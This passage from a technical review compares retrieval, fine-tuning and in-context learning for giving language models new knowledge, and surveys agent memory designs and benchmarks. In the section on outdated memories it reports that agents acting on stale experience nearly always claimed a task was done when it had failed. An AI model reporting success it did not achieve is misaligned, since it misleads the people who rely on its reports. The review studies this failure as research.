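Neither retrieval nor further training helped reliably. Large gains and losses also partly cancel out in the averages. For example, training all of Mistral's weights raised its score on WebQuestions, a set of web-search questions, by 4.8 points and lowered its score on Natural Questions by 8.5.

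One of Lu and colleagues' examples shows how retrieval can fail. The model was asked who was originally cast as Indiana Jones, and the search returned text that mentioned Indiana Jones and contained the phrase "originally was cast". But the phrase referred to the actor Paul Picerni and a different role. The model answered "Paul Picerni" instead of the correct answer, Tom Selleck.

The scoring and the size of the collection searched also affect the results. Soudani and colleagues found that a keyword search raised Mistral's PopQA score from 21.5% to 49.6%, but Han, He and colleagues, testing a slightly newer Mistral, found a rise only from 22.0% to 22.7%. Soudani and colleagues accepted any reply that contained the right answer, even if it also gave other names, and searched only pages about subjects in the test. Han, He and colleagues required an exact match and searched all of English Wikipedia.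 These differences probably account for much of the gap.

Counting repaired and spoiled answers separately gives a clearer picture than an average. Han, He and colleagues did this for two trained memory modules on 38,627 questions. Their own module repaired 704 answers and spoiled 381, a net gain of

(704 − 381) / 38,627 ≈ 0.8%

An earlier module repaired 633 and spoiled 482, so most of the newer module's advantage came from doing less damage.

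### How many questions repay a write

Updating the weights takes a lot of computation once, while retrieval adds computation to every question. When Lu and colleagues timed a model with 7 billion weights, retrieval increased the wait for the first token from 32 to 135 milliseconds and cut the writing speed from 53 to 25 tokens per second. A weight update doesn't change these speeds unless it makes the model larger.

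Training pays for itself once the savings on questions cover its cost:

number of questions = (cost of training − cost of indexing) / (extra cost of retrieval per question)

A common estimate is that training takes 6 arithmetic operations per weight for each token, and reading takes 2. If indexing and searching cost little by comparison, the size of the model cancels out:

number of questions ≈ 6T / 2r = 3T / r

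Here T is the number of tokens in training, counting repeats, and r is the number of retrieved tokens the model reads per question. Yang and colleagues trained on 455 million tokens twice, so T is 910 million. If the model reads 2,000 retrieved tokens per question, retrieval will have used as much compute as training after about 1.4 million questions, or roughly 5,200 for each of the 265 documents.

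For a single fact of 20 tokens, the same recipe requires 20 × 350 × 2 = 14,000 tokens of training. Embedding the fact for a datastore takes about 1/2,100 as much computation, even with an encoder as large as the model. The training makes up for its extra computation after 21 questions about that fact. Training may be reasonable for a company's most requested policies, but many facts in a large collection may never come up. Training on the whole collection makes up for its extra computation only if there are, on average, at least 21 questions per fact.

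The true figure is higher than 1.4 million questions, because the estimate leaves out the compute GPT-4 Turbo used to write the synthetic text. Even if an 8-billion-weight model had written it, generating the 455 million tokens would add at least 230,000 questions. If a fact changes before the training has saved as much compute as it used, the model also has to be trained again, while a datastore needs only a new record.

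Training breaks even sooner, after about 550,000 questions, if the alternative is to put a whole 5,000-token document in the context for every question. Saving and reusing the document's key-value cache would raise the break-even point again.

Trained memory modules have a similar trade-off. *MEMO* (Quek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) puts new knowledge into a separate model, so the work of looking something up doesn't depend on the size of the collection. But such modules still have to be trained, and training those in Lu and colleagues' system took about 1,800 GPU-hours.

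The formula also assumes that both methods answer equally well. In Yang and colleagues' test, the trained model without retrieval was about 4 points less accurate than the original model with retrieval. Combining training and retrieval scored highest, but it saves nothing per question because each question still requires a search.

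## Which method lets a model use new information flexibly?

A language model can usually use a new fact more flexibly when the fact is in its context than when it is stored in its weights. The difference is largest when answering a question requires the fact in a form that training did not cover. Weight updates often work as well or better for learning one pattern from many examples.

### The reversal curse

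A person who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also answer "Who was the first woman in space?" In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that language models often fail to do this with facts learned in training. They invented 30 facts with the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and 30 with the description first. They wrote each fact in 30 ways without changing its order, fine-tuned GPT-3 on the sentences and asked it new questions in both directions.

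| Order in the training text | Question in the same order | Question in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The name-first facts scored only 50% in the trained direction partly because a whole description is harder to match exactly than a name.

When a model was trained on a fact that put a name before a description, then given the description and asked for the name, it gave the right name no more probability than a random one. Larger models also failed, as did models trained on more facts or on extra facts that appeared in both orders. But models could easily reverse a fact when it was in the prompt.

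Berglund and colleagues found a similar pattern in questions about real people. GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. When given the parent's name from those correctly answered pairs, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son. This evidence is less direct than the test with invented people, because the researchers did not know what GPT-4's training text contained.

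*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that reversing a fact does not always mean swapping the names. "Plato taught Aristotle" implies that Aristotle was Plato's student, not that Aristotle taught Plato, so a good test has to ask for the correct inverse.

### Why training works in one direction

Berglund and colleagues suggest that the training signal explains why a model trained on "A is B" can fail to infer "B is A". A gradient step on "A is B" improves the prediction of B from A but does not reward predicting A from B.

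The matrix memory that model editors assume shows how this could happen. It turns a key k into a value Wk. If the key for A has length 1, a gradient step with a learning rate of 1 on "A is B" gives

new W = W + (v_B − W k_A) k_Aᵀ

A later question about B uses the key k_B. The step has changed the answer to that question by

(v_B − W k_A) × (k_A · k_B)

If the two keys are orthogonal, the answer does not change. If they overlap, the answer shifts towards B, which does not help the memory get from B to A. By contrast, when the sentence is in the context, both names have entries in the key-value cache, so attention can match either one and then look up the words around it.

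Other training objectives reduce the problem. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks in text, scored about 80% on a reversal task on which Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. This greatly improved performance on reversal tasks.

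These remedies may work by teaching the missing direction separately. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that models could answer a reversed question only if training had explicitly required them to predict the entity that was the answer. The models' internal vectors were also consistent with a separate entry for each direction, with little sign of a single fact usable in both.

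### Reversal in newer models

Newer models have a much smaller gap on well-known facts. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage that led up to it. They then asked about the stored facts in both directions. Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of them in the original direction and 74% in reverse. With reasoning, these figures rose to about 95% and 93%.

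On multiple-choice questions, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones. Calderon and colleagues concluded that the models hold the association in both directions but cannot always recall it. A simpler explanation is that the list of options supplies the missing name. If a model is asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and Oasis is one of the options, it only has to recall where Oasis first played, which is the direction it learned.

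Reasoning may help in the same way. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026), models learned to propose possible names and check each against what they knew, which produced some correct reversals. But strict reversals from the weights remained difficult, and putting the facts in the context worked best.

Wikipedia facts are also an easier test than invented ones, because other training text may state them in both orders. GPT-5's small gap therefore does not show that it could reverse a fact it had learned in only one order.

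### The same facts in the weights and in the context

Reversal is only one kind of inference. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They either fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents containing invented information or put the same documents in its context. They then measured which of several possible answers the model assigned the highest probability, without showing it the options.

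The model reversed the facts about Berglund and colleagues' invented people almost perfectly when the whole dataset was in its context. After fine-tuning, it scored near zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing among the four names. The fine-tuned model always chose names it had learned to produce as answers in training, and the right name was never one of them. This bias therefore contributed to the gap between the two methods, along with the failure to learn the reversed facts.

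Having the information in the context helped less with 100 comparisons between nonsense words than it had with the invented people. Given "femp are more dangerous than glon", for example, the model had to choose whether glon are less or more dangerous than femp. In a preliminary experiment, replacing the people's names with nonsense words also made in-context reversal worse, so the unfamiliar words may have interfered with the model's reasoning.

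Another test used syllogisms, in which two statements imply a third. From "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", the model should infer that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning beat chance, perhaps because simple word associations sometimes lead to the right answer. Those associations mislead when "all" becomes "some". The model did much better when the statements were in its context than when it was fine-tuned on them.

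The largest test used a hierarchy of 110 categories, based on real animals and objects but with nonsense names. Dogs became "gruds", mammals became "abmes" and warm-blooded became "rony". The facts were spread across 2,200 short articles. If gruds are abmes and abmes are rony, the model should conclude that gruds are rony.

Putting the documents in the context worked moderately better than fine-tuning overall, including on reversals and syllogisms. Fine-tuning also did better than chance on reversals in this test, because the model could use related facts to infer the answer. For example, a model that has learned that eagles have wings has a clue that eagles are birds, even if it has seen only "birds include eagles". In the hardest part of the test, the only fact the documents gave about a category was the larger category it belonged to, and the model had to infer everything else from that.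 Having the documents in the context barely helped there.

These results come from one family of models. On some parts of the hierarchy test, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B did worse with the documents in its context than after fine-tuning. Models differ in how well they use a long context. Even with the larger model, Lampinen and colleagues put only an eighth of the documents in the context for the largest datasets, because longer contexts caused interference.

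### Training on the model's own inferences

The same researchers then used in-context reasoning to improve fine-tuning. They asked a language model to rephrase and reverse each training sentence. They also gave it the whole dataset along with one document, and asked it to work out what followed from that document and the others together. They added the resulting text to the training data.

Fine-tuning on this larger set did nearly as well as in-context learning on the invented people. It did better than both in-context learning and ordinary fine-tuning on the syllogisms and many parts of the hierarchy test. As with synthetic rewriting at scale, the extra work happens before training, and the model can later answer without the documents.

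This method works only if the added text includes the kind of inference that a later question needs. The number of possible inferences grows quickly with the number of facts. A thousand facts form 499,500 pairs, and some questions require three facts or more. A system that keeps the facts in a datastore only has to combine the ones a question needs, provided that the search finds them.

### Latent learning

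In *Latent learning*, Lampinen and colleagues connect these failures to rat experiments that Hugh Blodgett began in 1929 and Edward Tolman developed further. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze and ignored the food and water in it. When the experimenters returned them to the maze hungry or thirsty, the rats went quickly to whichever one they needed. They had learned something they had no use for at the time, which is called latent learning. Damage to the hippocampus impairs this ability in some experiments but not in others.

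Lampinen and colleagues argue that neural networks usually lack this ability when they learn through weight updates. Suppose a model trains on the text "Plato taught Aristotle" followed by the question "Who did Plato teach?" There are then four conditions to test:

| Question | With the sentence in the context | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Who did Plato teach? | Usually right | Usually right |
| Who taught Aristotle? | Usually right | Usually wrong |

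The model's success in the top-right condition shows that its weights hold the fact, and its success in the bottom-left condition shows that it can reverse the fact. So it has what it needs for the bottom-right condition, but it still fails there because training never required it to combine the two. Retrieving the sentence turns the bottom-right condition into the bottom-left one, where the model succeeds.

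### Codebooks, reversals and mazes

To test this argument, Lampinen and colleagues trained new networks on several artificial tasks. One task used 4,096 codebooks, each translating 40 input symbols into output symbols. Some training texts listed all of a codebook's translations, some used the codebook to encode a message, and others did both. For certain codebooks, they left some symbols out of every message, so the network saw those symbols' translations only in the lists.

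The trained network could recite these translations, and it could use them to encode a message when the list was in its context. Without the list, it almost always failed to encode messages made of these symbols.

The reversal task had 1,000 invented entities and 20,000 relations between them. Training included the reverse of 99% of these relations. The network scored close to zero on the 200 whose reverse was left out, so practice at reversing other facts had not taught it to reverse these.

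A third task recreated the rat experiments in simulated mazes with 20 objects. Agents learned to find 15 of the objects in each maze and often passed the other five on the way. In one version they trained by reinforcement learning from images, and in another they learned to copy the best routes, written as text. The researchers then sent them to the five objects that had never been goals in that maze. The agents did much worse on these than on the familiar goals, although they sometimes reached one by exploring.

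### What oracle retrieval fixed

The researchers next gave the networks oracle retrieval during both training and testing. This always placed at least one relevant past experience in the context, usually among irrelevant ones. The networks did very well on the untrained reversals and codebook symbols. The maze agents also improved significantly, but still did much worse on the new goals than on familiar ones. Following a long route to a new goal requires many correct decisions, while a reversal requires only one.

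Retrieval helped less on a version of the semantic hierarchy. When similar things shared many properties, the network without retrieval could already answer fairly well by association. Retrieval helped more when the researchers weakened these clues, but the benefit was still limited.

Lampinen and colleagues also ruled out some simpler explanations for the gains. Retrieved text gives a network more tokens to process, so they trained one without retrieval on much larger batches, and it still failed. They also tested whether a more varied context was enough by supplying only irrelevant experiences. This did not help either, so the gains depended on the content of the retrieved experiences.

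The networks also needed practice at learning within a single document. In the original reversal task, one-eighth of the training texts contained a relation and its reverse together. Without these texts, a network with oracle retrieval scored about 12% on the untrained reversals. Similar changes reduced its score on the codebook test to about 6% and made the reinforcement-learning maze agent fail on new goals. Having the right text in context is therefore not enough, because the network must first learn to use it. This may also explain the small benefit on the hierarchy task, whose documents offered little such practice.

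None of these experiments tested a real search, so they show what a network can do with the right memory, but not how often a practical system would find it. Search matters especially for latent learning, because the useful experience may have been about something other than the present question. A keyword search for "Aristotle" would easily find "Plato taught Aristotle". But if an agent saved a maze route under the goal "blue pyramid", a search for "red sphere" would find it only if the record also listed what the agent had passed on the way. For the text version of the mazes, the researchers selected routes that contained the new goal and started near the agent's current position. A deployed agent would have to make that selection itself.

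### Knock-on effects of a changed fact

Changing one fact often changes others. If a model learns that Jack Depp is the son of Johnny Depp, it should also infer that Jack is the brother of Lily-Rose Depp. Roi Cohen and colleagues called these consequences ripple effects, and in 2024 published a benchmark of about 5,000 edits to test whether models account for them. Leading methods for editing weights failed to change the related facts consistently. Stating the changed fact in the prompt, known as in-context editing, gave the best results.

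This fits the earlier experiments on facts like those about the invented metal Zorvathine. The model applied and combined such facts much better when they were in its prompt than when they were stored in its weights.

A model can use new information more flexibly when it is in the context, because the model can work out its consequences when a question calls for them. Suppose new measurements show that Zorvathine melts when cooled below −20 °C, not below −10 °C as previously thought. A Zorvathine spoon in a freezer at −15 °C should stay solid. If the corrected fact is in the context, the model can compare the two temperatures. A weight update that only teaches the model to say "−20 °C" may leave its answer about the spoon unchanged.

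Stored text can have the same problem when it contains conclusions as well as facts. If someone had saved the note "Do not put Zorvathine spoons in the freezer", correcting the melting point would leave the note unchanged. A search might then return both the new melting point and the old note, and the model would have to detect the conflict. Fine-tuning a model on its own inferences carries the same risk, because an inference can remain after the fact it came from is corrected.

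### When weight updates generalise as well or better

Early comparisons often unfairly favoured in-context learning because they set very large models that learned from examples in the prompt against much smaller fine-tuned models. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) compared the two methods at equal model size, using OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion weights and 16 examples for each method.

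The models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and were then tested on pairs in which shared words can be misleading. For example, "The dog was chased by the cat" does not imply that the dog chased the cat. In the model with 13 billion weights, fine-tuning beat in-context learning by 11 percentage points after training on one dataset and by 8 after training on another. In the model with 30 billion weights, fine-tuning was 2 points behind after training on the first dataset and level after training on the second. Fine-tuning therefore does not always generalise worse than in-context learning, although its advantage disappeared in the largest model, which was also the best at learning from its context. These models predate the long contexts and stronger in-context learning of current systems.

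Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, used artificial languages so that no model could have seen the material before. Their grammars build strings from nested rules. In one grammar, a symbol can become either "3 1" or "1 2 3", and other rules arrange such groups into larger ones. They gave example strings from a language, without instructions, to 18 models with up to 13 billion weights.

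They then compared new valid strings with invalid ones that differed by a single edit. The AUC score is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen valid string a higher probability than a randomly chosen invalid one, so guessing gives 0.5. With enough examples, such as 512, every fine-tuned model scored above 0.99. In-context learning varied much more. With up to 32 examples, which fit in every model's context, the average for each model family ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral. Given the same number of examples, fine-tuning did better in most models, though in-context learning came close in a few.

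The advantage did not carry over to different grammars. When the researchers changed one to five of the rules, the two methods did about equally well, and both generalised well only to the most similar language. In-context learning also got worse when the strings used tokens the model had rarely seen in its original training, while fine-tuning was less affected.

These findings are compatible with the reversal curse. Every string in the artificial language illustrates the same grammar, which the model must apply again in the test, and many examples of a rule can make up for how narrow each one is. In the reversal tests, the model has to use a single fact in a way it never practised during training.

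Confavreux and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B learned to classify pairs of numbers about as quickly and accurately from fine-tuning as from examples in its context. Fine-tuning was less biased towards comparing which number was larger, but it changed the model's internal vectors more. By the middle layers of the fine-tuned model, the vectors for different inputs had collapsed into two groups, one for each label. With the examples in context, the model kept more detail about each input. The collapse after fine-tuning may partly explain why training on one task leaves less information available for another, though the experiment did not test a second task.

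Fine-tuned models sometimes combine facts from separate documents. Lampinen and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a model learned that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German and that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. When a prompt asked the model to respond as Latent's AI, it could answer in German. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that associations between the names may explain this, and note that such successes are usually infrequent. Still, these successes show that weight updates can support some inferences that no training document states.

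### Merging many experiences

A search returns a few records, while training can combine information from all of them. Suppose an agent has recorded 10,000 journeys along the same road, and their times vary around the true average with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. If the errors are independent, an average of n journeys has a typical error of

10 / √n minutes

Four retrieved journeys give an estimate with a typical error of 5 minutes. A model that has learned from all 10,000 could reduce this to 0.1 minutes. A program could also average all the records if someone knew to calculate that average, but skills such as translation depend on a very large number of regularities that nobody has listed.

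Lampinen and colleagues found signs of this difference in a preliminary test of a made-up procedure for rewriting mathematical formulas. One rule turned bˣ into xᵇ, and another replaced "sin" with "meep". With few examples, Gemini did better when the examples were in its context than when it was fine-tuned on them. Adding more examples to the context made little difference, but fine-tuning on more examples steadily improved the model. Current models may make better use of many examples in the context, but they still have to process those examples, or read them from a saved cache, each time they use the skill.

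Merging also lets a model infer information that no single record contains. A network that has learned that many kinds of bird have wings can guess that an unfamiliar bird has them too. A datastore with no record about that bird cannot supply the answer directly, and searching for similar birds helps only if the model can tell which of their properties are likely to carry over. But merging also causes mistakes with exceptions. For example, a model may guess that an unfamiliar flightless bird can fly, and one retrieved sentence about that bird can correct the guess.

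## How do agents keep a memory over long work?

An agent is a language model that works on a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a file system. Its instructions, actions and tool results can outgrow its context, and a new session starts without them. Software around the model therefore has to save some of them and return them to the context later. Han and colleagues distinguish memory from plain retrieval and long contexts because memory involves deciding what to store, update and delete.

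### The memory loop

Suppose an agent manages a laboratory's supplies, and its memory contains the note "Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C". A chemist writes that, according to new measurements, the threshold is −20 °C. The agent first extracts what may matter later, often by prompting a language model to list the facts in the message. It then searches its memory for related notes and decides what to do with the new fact.

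In *CMI-Mem*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to make this decision. For an event, the model can add a new record, update an old one, merge the new record with the old one or skip the event. Each record links to the conversation it came from, so a later search can return the original words as well as the summary.

The system has to choose what to save before it receives any questions. Wang and colleagues therefore reward their model both for answering test questions correctly and for storing something new. They estimate novelty by taking the embeddings of the conversation and the proposed record, subtracting the part of each that existing records explain, and measuring the cosine similarity of the remainders.

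Suppose the only stored record is (1, 0, 0), the conversation is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the proposed record is (0.6, 0, 0.8). The proposed record and the conversation have a similarity of 0.36, but this comes entirely from the first component, which the store already covers. Removing that component leaves (0, 0.8, 0) for the conversation and (0, 0, 0.8) for the proposed record, which have a similarity of 0. Training favours moderate scores, to discourage both repetition and irrelevant novelty.

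### Five designs

Packer and colleagues introduced MemGPT in 2023. It borrows from operating systems, which move data between a computer's fast memory and its disk. The context acts as the fast memory and holds the instructions, a short block of key facts and the latest messages. When the context is nearly full, the system sends the model a warning, and the model can save important details. The system then moves older messages to a searchable store and leaves a summary in their place. The model can call a search function to bring old material back into the context.

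Mem0 (2025) stores short facts. One model call extracts them from new messages, and another compares each fact with similar stored ones to determine whether to add, update or delete a record. Every write therefore requires computation. *StaleBench* (2026) measured a similar process in LangMem, a memory library from the company LangChain. Processing 329 statements took 1.3 model calls per statement and 3.1 hours in total. The library also stored guesses that were not in any of the statements, such as that the user was probably interested in cycling.

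Agentic Context Engineering (ACE) keeps a playbook of strategies and lessons. After each task, it reviews what worked and adds or revises individual entries.

Other agents keep notes in plain files. AAIF's *Agent memory* describes a tool from Anthropic that lets its Claude models write, read, edit and delete notes in a folder. The application running the model controls how the notes are stored. People can easily read these files, but old decisions, duplicates and guesses tend to pile up in them.

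Compaction replaces the earlier part of a long conversation with a summary when the context is nearly full. The coding agents Claude Code and Codex do this automatically. The model loses any detail missing from the summary unless it can find that detail elsewhere, such as in a file.

### Continual Learning Bench

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested whether memory makes agents better at a series of related problems. The six domains are software engineering, radio monitoring, disease forecasting, database queries, poker and sales forecasting. Each contains regularities that an agent can discover only through experience. In the database task, for example, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with cryptic table names and inconsistent price formats, and it earns more by using fewer exploratory queries. Some of the names and formats change halfway through.

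To isolate learning from general ability, the benchmark compares each system's average reward with memory, R_mem, with its reward when it starts every problem afresh, R_none. It then divides the difference by the room for improvement:

gain = (R_mem − R_none) / (R_max − R_none)

On the database task, Claude Code scored 22.05 out of 40 points with memory and 8.20 without. Its gain was therefore 13.85 of the 31.80 points it had missed without memory, or 44%. The table gives average gains across all six domains, with 95% confidence intervals where Asawa and colleagues report them.

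| System | Model | Gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30.40 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $38.60 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $31.50 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.30 |
| Full context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.40 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | $27.20 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.80 |
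| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.30 |

Keeping the whole history in the context gave the highest gain, but memory systems can only be compared fairly on the same model. With Sonnet 4.6, full context beat the notepad by about 7 points and roughly matched Claude Code. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 matched full context at the same cost, while ACE cost more than three times as much for less than half the gain.

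The best memory method also depended on the task. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 earned 17.2 points on the database task and full context earned 13.9. On the radio task, Mem0 earned 33.8 out of 90 and full context earned 46.2. The radio task requires building a map of transmitters over 90 scans, during which some transmitters stop broadcasting for long periods. The difference may arise because a stored fact about what a table name means can be understood on its own, while the map depends on combining many observations.

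A system can have a high gain and still perform poorly. With Sonnet 4.6, the notepad gained 0.80 points on the disease task, but this only raised its score from a very poor −1.58 to −0.78. On a second measure, which compares every system with GPT-5.4 working without memory, the notepad averaged 3.5% and full context averaged 22.3%.

### Failures to reuse and revise

Agents sometimes failed to use what they had seen. One worked through 20 clinical studies, estimating survival for 36 groups of patients in each. It had seen variables such as family history and cognitive scores in earlier studies, but the fifteenth dataset lacked them. The agent dismissed the 28 groups defined by those variables as belonging to "a different study schema", gave them all the same estimates, and earned almost nothing for that study.

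Another agent revised its beliefs too readily. While forecasting furniture sales, it decided that its last forecast for a bed frame in New York had been too high, so it predicted flat sales of about 230 a year. When its overall score fell from 0.945 to 0.936, it predicted growth from 321 to 580 over five years. It should have given more weight to the long-run trend in its earlier data than to one round of feedback.

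An agent can retrieve the right fact and still not use it. In one experiment in *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the retrieved memories included the correct, latest value in 55 episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them.

### Memory for conversations

LoCoMo tests memory for long conversations over many sessions. LongMemEval has 500 questions about a user's chat history, including some about facts that have changed. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) ran several memory systems on both benchmarks in *ContextFact*. The results below use GPT-4.1-mini for LoCoMo and Qwen3.5-27B for LongMemEval. The token figures are the average amount of history or stored memory the model read for each question.

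| Method | LoCoMo accuracy | LoCoMo tokens | LongMemEval accuracy | LongMemEval tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 84.0% | 20,441 | 83.2% | 103,726 |
| RAG | 63.9% | 1,945 | 49.0% | 1,965 |
| Mem0 | 62.1% | 1,408 | 76.8% | 1,192 |
| ContextFact, facts only | 85.6% | 932 | 87.6% | 974 |
| ContextFact, full version | 87.3% | 4,139 | 91.0% | 2,854 |

ContextFact stores each fact with the reasons, circumstances and outcome needed to understand it, even if these come from different parts of a session. The full version also builds a profile of each person, project or object by going back to the original conversation. This helped most with questions that combine several facts, where accuracy with Qwen3.5-27B on LoCoMo rose from 77% to 84%.

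Two further tests help explain why a good memory can beat the full history while a poor one scores far below it. In the first, Huang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B the entire contents of each memory store to rule out search errors. All seven stores they tested from earlier systems scored below the original conversation on questions about single facts, so extraction had lost details or made them harder to use. In the second, they kept only the original sessions that contained the evidence. This raised accuracy on questions about time or about several sessions by 5 to 17 points over the full history, so irrelevant text had been lowering accuracy.

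Mem0's result on LongMemEval shows how much accuracy depends on what a memory system extracts. Mem0 rarely saved what the assistant had said, and on the 56 questions about this it scored 14%, compared with 98% for the full history. On the other 444 questions, it did slightly better than the full history, at 85% to 81%.

The model that answers the questions affects accuracy more than the model that builds the memory. In ContextFact, changing the model that built the memory moved LoCoMo accuracy by less than 2 points, while changing the model that answered the questions moved it by 7 to 8. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 94.0% with memories it had built itself and 93.6% with memories built by Qwen3.5-27B. An inexpensive model may therefore be good enough for writing memories, which agents do often.

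A model can overlook a detail even when all the evidence is in its context. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, a 2026 paper, describes a LongMemEval question about how many fish tanks a user has. The user had mentioned three, but one of them only once, while asking about something else. The agent answered two, even though the LongMemEval question itself referred to the third tank.

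### The Continual Learning Exam

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests agents on longer professional work. It has 120 tasks, each with five levels that build on one another, and an agent must pass each level to reach the next. In one task, an engineer's assistant compares two versions of a processor design, diagnoses a bug, adapts the fix, checks its security and writes a notice to customers. The agent keeps its memory from one task to the next.

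The best of 17 set-ups, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 42.2% of the levels with one attempt at each. With feedback and a second attempt, it passed 47.7% and completed all five levels in 28 tasks. Newer models have since overtaken Opus 5.

These scores do not measure what memory contributed, because the exam had no runs with the memory reset between tasks. The completion rate is also low partly because one failure ends a task. With a second attempt, Opus 5 passed 86% of first levels. Among the tasks that reached each later level, it passed 66%, 69%, 85% and 70%. The pass rate did not decline steadily, although only the tasks it handled well reached the later levels.

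The software around the model made a large difference. Hermes-Agent scored higher than OpenClaw, another agent program, with all six models that ran on both. With feedback, Hermes-Agent averaged 28.2% and OpenClaw averaged 16.8%. The two programs may differ in more than their memories, so these results do not show which memory design is better.

### Memories that get worse with rewriting

Repeatedly summarising an agent's experience can damage its memory. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. The model updated a set of written lessons after each puzzle, with the correct solutions available. After ten rounds of updates, it solved only 53% of the same puzzles. When it instead wrote the lessons in a single pass over all the solutions, it solved every puzzle.

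Choosing puzzles that the model had already solved makes the fall look larger than it would on an ordinary set. A repeat with 33 puzzles and ten runs found a smaller drop, from 58.5% without memory to 38.5% after ten rounds. Agents that controlled their own memories also improved at first and then declined:

| Model | No memory | Best score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
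| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Zhang and colleagues traced the damage to lessons that combined unrelated problems, left out the conditions under which they applied, or fitted only a few examples. Keeping records of past attempts often worked about as well as drawing lessons from them. On AppWorld, a test of tasks in simulated apps, Qwen3.5-27B scored 66% without memory and 73% with its past attempts in the context. With ACE's playbook, it scored 65%, or 76% when the system could learn from correct solutions.

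Rewriting stored facts less often can also help. *AtomMem* (2026) tested a system on LoCoMo that changed a fact only when new information contradicted it. With 301 rewrites, it gave better answers than a version that made 959 because it rewrote a fact whenever new information about the same subject came up.

### Outdated memories

An accurate memory becomes harmful if the world changes and the agent keeps following it. In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) simulated an agent that had to choose the right tool for each task, then, without telling the agent, changed which tool worked. After the change, the agent succeeded 31% of the time with no memory and 21% with an append-only memory, which never removes anything. A fixed program made the agent's choices, not a language model, so the experiment shows how an old record can do harm but doesn't measure how often a real model would follow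 one.

*Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in six language models. In one test, an agent added people to a calendar event using a field called "attendees". The service then renamed the field "guests". It still accepted requests that used the old field, but ignored what the field contained. The tool description the agent received for the next event listed "guests", but the agent still used "attendees". It reported success, although the event had no participants.

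In some tests, the documentation gave the range of a value but not its meaning, such as whether priority 1 is the highest or the lowest. In these tests, agents succeeded 63% of the time without earlier experience, 100% with valid experience and 23% with outdated experience. When the documentation was complete, agents without experience succeeded in 88% to 100% of runs, depending on the type of change, while those with outdated experience succeeded in 26% to 49%. Agents with experience rarely looked anything up, and in 347 of the 348 failed runs with complete documentation, they reported that the task was done.

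Conversation histories, notes files, retrieved notes and saved skills all caused this failure, so keeping the full context does not prevent it. Telling the agent about the update barely helped. Checking the result after each action helped more, but more than doubled the number of model calls. The services in these tests silently accepted wrong requests. An error message would give the agent a clearer sign that its memory was out of date.

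### Replacing old facts without losing them

The simplest remedy is to replace an old value when a new one arrives. Zhou and colleagues tested this with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on part of MemoryAgentBench, which presents facts in sequence and later contradicts some of them. Accuracy was 58% when every version of a fact stayed in use and 89% when only the latest did.

Replacement is harder when nobody states the new fact and the agent has to infer it from failures. TEPA handles this by counting how often a record has succeeded, s, and failed, f, and withdrawing the record from search when

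(s + 1) / (s + f + 2) < 0.3

A record with ten successes would need 25 failures to fall below this limit, so a second rule withdraws records that have done badly in recent attempts. With both rules, the simulated agent succeeded 95% of the time after the change. But the method depends on recognising that two records concern the same thing. It also scored only 4% on MemoryAgentBench questions that required several facts, and zero on a much longer version of the single-fact test.

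Deleting the old value, however, makes questions about the past harder to answer. In *PACMI* (2026), a system that rewrote memories in place answered only 42% of such questions correctly. If the laboratory's agent replaces −10 °C with −20 °C, it can no longer explain why someone rejected a Zorvathine container last year. Overwriting can also erase warnings. In *AMBER* (2026), a web agent that rewrote its memory at every step repeated a rejected action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 for one that only added to its memory.

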